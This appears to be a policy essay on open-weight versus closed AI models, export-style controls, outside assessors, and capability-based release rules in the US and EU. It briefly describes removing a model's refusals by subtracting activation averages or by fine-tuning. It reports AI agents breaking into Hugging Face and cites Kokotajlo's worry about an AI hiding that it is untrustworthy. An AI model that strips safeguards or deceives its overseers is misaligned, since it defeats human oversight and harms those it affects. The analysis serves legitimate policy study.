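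The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

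Fable 5 also disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so one letter to one of the four companies selling the model was enough to stop all the sales. Switching to another American developer might not have helped for long, because OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request later that month. The leading American companies compete with one another, but they all answer to the same government, so a check on that government's power over AI has to come partly from models it can't switch off.

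Some European politicians called the American government's power a "kill switch". Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks they exaggerated. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to the jailbreak, and says Washington could pressure its allies in ways that would hurt its own companies less. Still, when the European Union's most senior digital official asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models, it gave him no guarantee. Reiners fears that Europe may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible as a result.

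The damage was limited, as Anthropic's older models stayed available and the company used the interruption to train a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Nobody could have added that filter to every copy of a downloaded model. Central control let the company repair a weakness, but it also let one government department cut off customers around the world without explaining why.

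### How much power comes with the weights

A European company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could have kept using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided. But that independence wouldn't give it as much power as Anthropic. If an AI company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model and a city government has enough for ten, the AI company can do 10,000 times as much work, even if both have the same weights. The AI company probably also has a newer model.

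Ten copies would be enough for the city to examine a contract or investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face did with a model weaker than its attacker. But they wouldn't let it compete in AI research or answer a propaganda campaign aimed at millions of people. So open weights make people less dependent on the leading companies without making them equally powerful. Premise 4 requires more, because the systems that check one another have to be comparable in how much work they can do as well as in skill.

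A government ministry or a large university can afford the machines needed to run Kimi K3, but most people can't and have to rent time on somebody else's. They still depend on a host, but not on a particular one, because any host can offer an open-weight model. If one host cuts a customer off, the customer can move to another and keep using the same model.

Bostrom couldn't say whether openness would help people who were already rich and powerful. If advanced AI needed only one more idea, a small group might find it first. If the main obstacle was compute, the rich and powerful would gain influence, but he didn't regard that as purely bad, because compute is spread over many countries and governments can control it to some extent. He thought a single company was more likely to gain a huge lead by making a secret discovery than by acquiring most of the world's computers. This is a reason to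 favour openness for anyone who trusts existing governments and voters more than whichever AI lab gets lucky. The argument is less appealing to anyone who hoped openness would make people more equal.

The independence that open weights give users is also temporary. If Chinese developers stopped publishing them, everyone would keep their existing copies, but these would soon be out of date, so users still depend on someone to keep releasing new ones.

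### What outsiders can study only with the weights

Anyone with access to a hosted model can ask it questions, look for jailbreaks and count how often it refuses. Researchers who have the weights can also see what happens inside the model as it answers. For example, they can give it a hundred harmful requests and a hundred harmless ones, record the numbers its layers calculate for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can then remove that difference while the model runs. If the model stops refusing, they have found part of what makes it refuse, and perhaps a way to make refusals harder to remove.

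Researchers also need the weights to find out what a model does without its developer's filters. CAISI could be sure that GLM-5.2's refusals came from the model itself because it ran the weights on its own servers. Testing how cheaply someone can remove a model's refusals also requires the weights, because researchers have to retrain the model. Some research, such as the Olmo study of memorisation, needs the training data too.

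A downloaded model also stays the same. A developer can change a hosted model during an experiment or withdraw it. Anyone halfway through a study of Fable 5 on 12 June, for example, had to stop for almost three weeks. If the weights are available, another team can repeat the study years later on the same model, and the developer can't prevent either team from publishing an embarrassing result.

But outsiders can do this only with open models, and the strongest models are closed. A weaker open model may not have the same faults, especially those that take some ability, such as hiding its aims. The public can therefore examine open models thoroughly and still miss what is wrong with the closed models that matter most.

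### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains that he changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the best AIs can do and many scientists can study them, but terrorists can't get the weights.

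He worries about what happens if a company builds AGI and tells hardly anyone. He guessed that an AI ability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear public anger, competition and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and one mistake could be catastrophic if the AI was trying to hide that it wasn't. If the AI did obey them, it could help them take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to do this, for instance if they feared prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

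Kokotajlo doesn't expect the White House to prevent this. He thinks a company that hid its AGI from the President might be shut down when somebody leaked the news. But if the company told the President first and stressed the need to keep the technology from China, the President would see the leaker as a traitor. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

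He suggests that once AI reaches a certain level, companies should publish the best test scores of their internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the companies use themselves. He also suggests that they publish their reasons for believing they aren't endangering anyone, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models.

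A reader objected that none of this would spread power, because whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI holds the power, and telling the public doesn't change who chooses them. The reader expected the government to take over if the developers tried to let everyone decide. Bostrom had similarly argued that when a company discloses what its AI can do, a government can see more easily when and where to seize control. Publishing the science and code makes seizing control harder, because the work then goes on in many places.

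That is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's plan as a way to distribute power, but not as a way to catch mistakes. Publicity also limits power somewhat, since people can't oppose a takeover they don't know about. Releasing the weights would do little to answer the objection either, because the developer would still have chosen the strongest AI's goals and would have a head start using it before anyone else had retrained a copy.

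### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 the leading companies began to let a few outsiders examine models they hadn't released. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of letting AI do AI research. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ, and expected Anthropic to revise its report accordingly.

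Outside access grew in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees could see almost as much as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow cuts. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations decide what to publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

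Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence for METR's conclusion about the speed of the company's research, so readers had to take much of that conclusion on trust. The comparison with banks is also generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't send government examiners away, whereas these assessors are there by agreement.

| | Customer of a hosted service | Assessor inside the company | Anyone with the weights |
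|---|---|---|---|
| **Models they can study** | Those on sale | Unreleased ones too, if the company agrees | Released ones, usually months behind the best |
| **Looking inside or retraining** | Only as far as the developer allows | Depends on the agreement | Yes, with enough compute |
| **Who can hold back their findings** | The developer can't edit them but can end access | The company, in part | Nobody at the developer |
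| **If the developer withdraws the model** | They lose it | They may lose it | They keep it |

Six people with excellent access are also far fewer than Kokotajlo's 10,000. They may find what they already know to look for, but they can't try as many ideas as a whole field of researchers. Giving thousands of academics monitored access to internal models would help, and wouldn't require any company to publish its weights. But it would make leaks more likely, and competitors would learn more about upcoming models.

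Inside access is more useful than downloading an older model for finding dangerous faults in the strongest models. But it doesn't protect people who depend on a model that someone else can switch off. No assessor could have kept Fable 5 running for its foreign customers in June. Those customers needed a model on machines they controlled, and one that was a few months behind would probably have been good enough for much of their work.

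## Rules that tie release to tested capability

If a model a few months behind the best is good enough for most people who want independence, governments have options between banning open weights and leaving them alone. They could let developers publish any model that passes tests for dangerous abilities and restrict only those that fail. Dario Amodei took roughly this position for Anthropic in late July 2026, and several American bills would put parts of it into law.

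### Testing instead of a ban

US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that a ban would not address the dangers he worries about.

He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Keeping weights private would do little to prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the army. His second worry is misuse and AI that escapes control. Open weights may well be riskier in these cases, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But a ban on business use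 wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

He also proposed requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

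The action on distillation may be hard to carry out. TNW's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba's Qwen lab used 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Amodei acknowledged that a company often can't identify such accounts until they have copied a good deal.

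All three measures could also help Anthropic's sales, including the tests, if open competitors fail them. That doesn't make the measures wrong, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pass mark.

### Whether a threshold is a ban under another name

Suppose a government allows open release only of models that are worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, which caused the alarm in April 2026. GLM-5.3, which scored slightly lower on ExploitBench, would have narrowly passed, but the next release from Z.ai or Moonshot probably wouldn't. Developers could still sell closed models of the same ability, because they can filter requests and limit who uses the dangerous features, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. As models improve, more of them would cross the line, until developers could openly release only models far behind the frontier.

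Amodei replies that nobody should decide this in advance. Tests should show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, for example with removable modules like those in GRAM. This is a fair answer for biology but a weaker one for hacking, because hacking ability grows with general skill, and a developer might have to release a model that is worse at programming to pass the tests. So the objection seems mostly right for hacking, at least for now.

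A better reply is that a model can fail today and pass later without changing, because what matters is the damage an attacker could do with it to the software people are running at the time. Say a model can build working attacks on 20 of 100 widely used programs, and the limit is five. Six months later the programs' makers have repaired 16 of the 20, the model succeeds against only four, and its developer can publish it. The rule has then delayed the release by six months, which is roughly the delay that the lag between closed and open models now produces by accident. For biology the delay could last for years, because people can't repair their defences against a virus nearly as fast.

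Closed companies might still use testing as an excuse never to publish anything. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain to prevent this. Leading labs want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions passed independent risk evaluations. But the bargain would bind only labs that wanted the protection.

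### What Z.ai's two weeks could achieve

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for safety testing. The German site KIberblick (2026) and the Chinese site IT Home (2026) both report that it released them on 28 August, after a two-week review, whereas noze dates the release to 25 August.

Z.ai had a good reason to wait. According to KIberblick, the company wrote on GLM-5.3's information page that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected, especially "further up the exploitation chain", meaning closer to a finished attack. In two-hour runs on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 105, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's agents were taking the same test when they broke into Hugging Face.

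Defenders who need seven months for repairs still have six and a half months of work left after a two-week head start. The developer can use those two weeks to train the model to refuse more often, and outside testers can measure its abilities, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But any extra safety training GLM-5.3 received doesn't seem to have achieved much, since simple techniques still got past its safeguards most of the time.

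Before it had the results, Z.ai had also announced how long the delay would last. A review like that can improve a model, but it can affect whether the model is released only if some result would make the developer withhold the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their best hacking models and can continue to do so because they don't release the weights.

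After the release, Z.ai could control what people did with GLM-5.3 only through the licence. IT Home reports that the licence requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Such companies could put the model in front of millions of people, so the condition has some use, but it does not cover a criminal who runs the model privately.

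During the review, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Unless Flash is much worse at hacking, holding back only the larger model protected people less than it appeared to.

A bigger difficulty for any rule based on testing is that fine-tuning can make a model more capable after its release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months. A government that tested GLM-5.2 in June and found it safe enough would have approved the starting point for a model that can build complete exploits. Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's training, but another lab or a foreign government might. Testers therefore have to assess what a skilled team could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

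### European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones until they become very capable. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on it. A developer is exempt from this if it publishes the weights, and information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. GLM-5.3's licence may not qualify, because of its condition for large companies, but an MIT licence should.

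A model with "systemic risk" loses this exemption. Whether or not the weights are public, its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It isn't clear what the security requirement means for a model that anyone can download.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its abilities, and may need to do so often. By Edwards and Emberson's figures, Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the threshold, while GPT-5 took more than six times the threshold and scored only slightly higher. A compute threshold is convenient because developers know before training whether they will cross it. But open developers are good at getting more ability out of less compute, so the threshold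 will tend to miss capable open models.

### American policy and the House report

The United States has no comparable law, and the White House has mostly acted on its own authority. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months changed their tone after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

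The government has mainly tried to help American open models compete. Hedlin mentions the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese models.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to remove. They think AI will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

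The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

That bar depends on where a model comes from, not on its tested capability. There are reasonable grounds for this if the concern is dependence on China, or a hidden flaw that ordinary tests would miss. But it does very little to prevent misuse. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming, and hackers would still have GLM-5.3 if those companies all stopped.

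### The bills before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI and a draft that Anthropic has circulated would all bring in some form of testing.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | When the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | When it is dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before any release of an advanced model, which needs approval |
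| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | When it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | When there is an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |

Open weights get little attention in the public discussion of these bills. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the first three nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions open weights. A power to block a release works on both open and closed models if the government uses it in time. Emergency powers over models already in use could switch off a company's service but could not delete downloaded copies. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary such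 powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

California had already run into this problem with its bill SB-1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that this requirement provoked debate about its effect on open-source development, since a developer can hardly promise to shut down a model on other people's computers. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

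The threshold in Anthropic's draft suits closed models much better than open ones. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the risk has to be both foreseeable and imminent. The government can wait until the danger from a closed model is close and then order the company to stop, but it has to act on an open model before release, when the first attack may be months away and hard to call imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's own warning that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

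Some proposals base a developer's duties on its size. The July version of the FRONTIER Act put heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that another draft, the Great American AI Act, covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A revenue threshold spares startups a lot of paperwork, but it could also exempt a lab that gives away a highly capable model and earns very little.

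*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July FRONTIER Act also counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no harm follows. If a theft that gives one group the weights is that serious, publishing equally dangerous weights for everyone deserves at least as much scrutiny.

### How far a national rule reaches

The US government can impose rules on American developers and cloud companies, but it can't give orders to Z.ai or find everyone who already has GLM-5.3. The EU's law covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market, and the Commission can tell them to withdraw or recall a model. But a developer with no European business may ignore a fine, and even one that complies can take down only its own download page, not the copies other people already have.

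A rule that applied only to American developers would currently keep very little capability from attackers, because the best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of the American ones. It would also push customers who want open weights towards Chinese models. Hedlin thinks the United States should publish strong open models partly so that it and China would give up something comparable by accepting a common safety standard. Otherwise, an American proposal for limits would look like an attempt to cripple China's industry.

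Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Agreement on hacking seems harder, since each government may want the other's computers to stay vulnerable.

China may restrict its open models for its own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such limits would affect the supply of new open models far more than anything in the American bills.

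Chip controls are the main way the United States can influence foreign developers without their governments' consent. Amodei says they make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. But they work slowly, and Kimi K2.5 shows how much a developer can do with modest compute. They also can't affect models that are already trained.

### One imagined model

Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a new model, Heron. Suppose also that the government allows this only if the model can build working exploits for fewer than 10 of 40 unpublished software flaws.

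The testers try three versions of Heron. The version the company would publish solves three flaws. With its refusals trained away, Heron solves six. After a month of extra training on hacking, and with good tools, it solves 12. An attacker can choose any of them, so the last result should count, and Heron fails. It would have passed easily if the government had tested only the version the company handed over.

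Forty flaws are too few for a reliable test. If the flaws are a random sample, a model that can exploit 30% of all such flaws has about a 20% chance of passing by exploiting nine or fewer. A model that can exploit only 20% has about a 27% chance of failing by exploiting ten or more. With 400 flaws and a limit of 100, each mistake would happen about 1% of the time. But someone would have to find 400 flaws that aren't in the model's training data, and replace them when they leak.

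The company shouldn't decide whether its model can be released, because it has already spent money on the model and wants to release it. An evaluator that the company pays wants to be hired again, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. A government agency avoids that problem but has to keep up with the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to test every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. After the unexplained order against Fable 5 in June, companies would also have good reason to want the limit in writing beforehand and a chance to appeal.

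So the agency refuses to let the company publish Heron's weights for now. The company offers Heron through a filtered service, gives security teams fuller access, and can ask for a new test every three months against newly repaired software.

Two months later, a Chinese lab publishes a model that solves 13 of the 40 flaws. If the agency keeps refusing, the American company loses customers while attackers use the Chinese model. But if the agency drops the limit altogether whenever a lab crosses it, the least careful lab in the world determines what every other lab may release.

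The agency could instead accept that the ability already public can't be contained, and apply the limit only to ability beyond it. Heron could then be released, because it adds almost nothing to what attackers have. The limit would still block a successor that solves 25 flaws, or a model that was no better at hacking but much better at biology. The agency would have to test the Chinese model itself instead of relying on the company's claim that the two are equal, and it could start the same day because the weights are public.

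The refusal would still have given defenders who used the filtered service a two-month head start.
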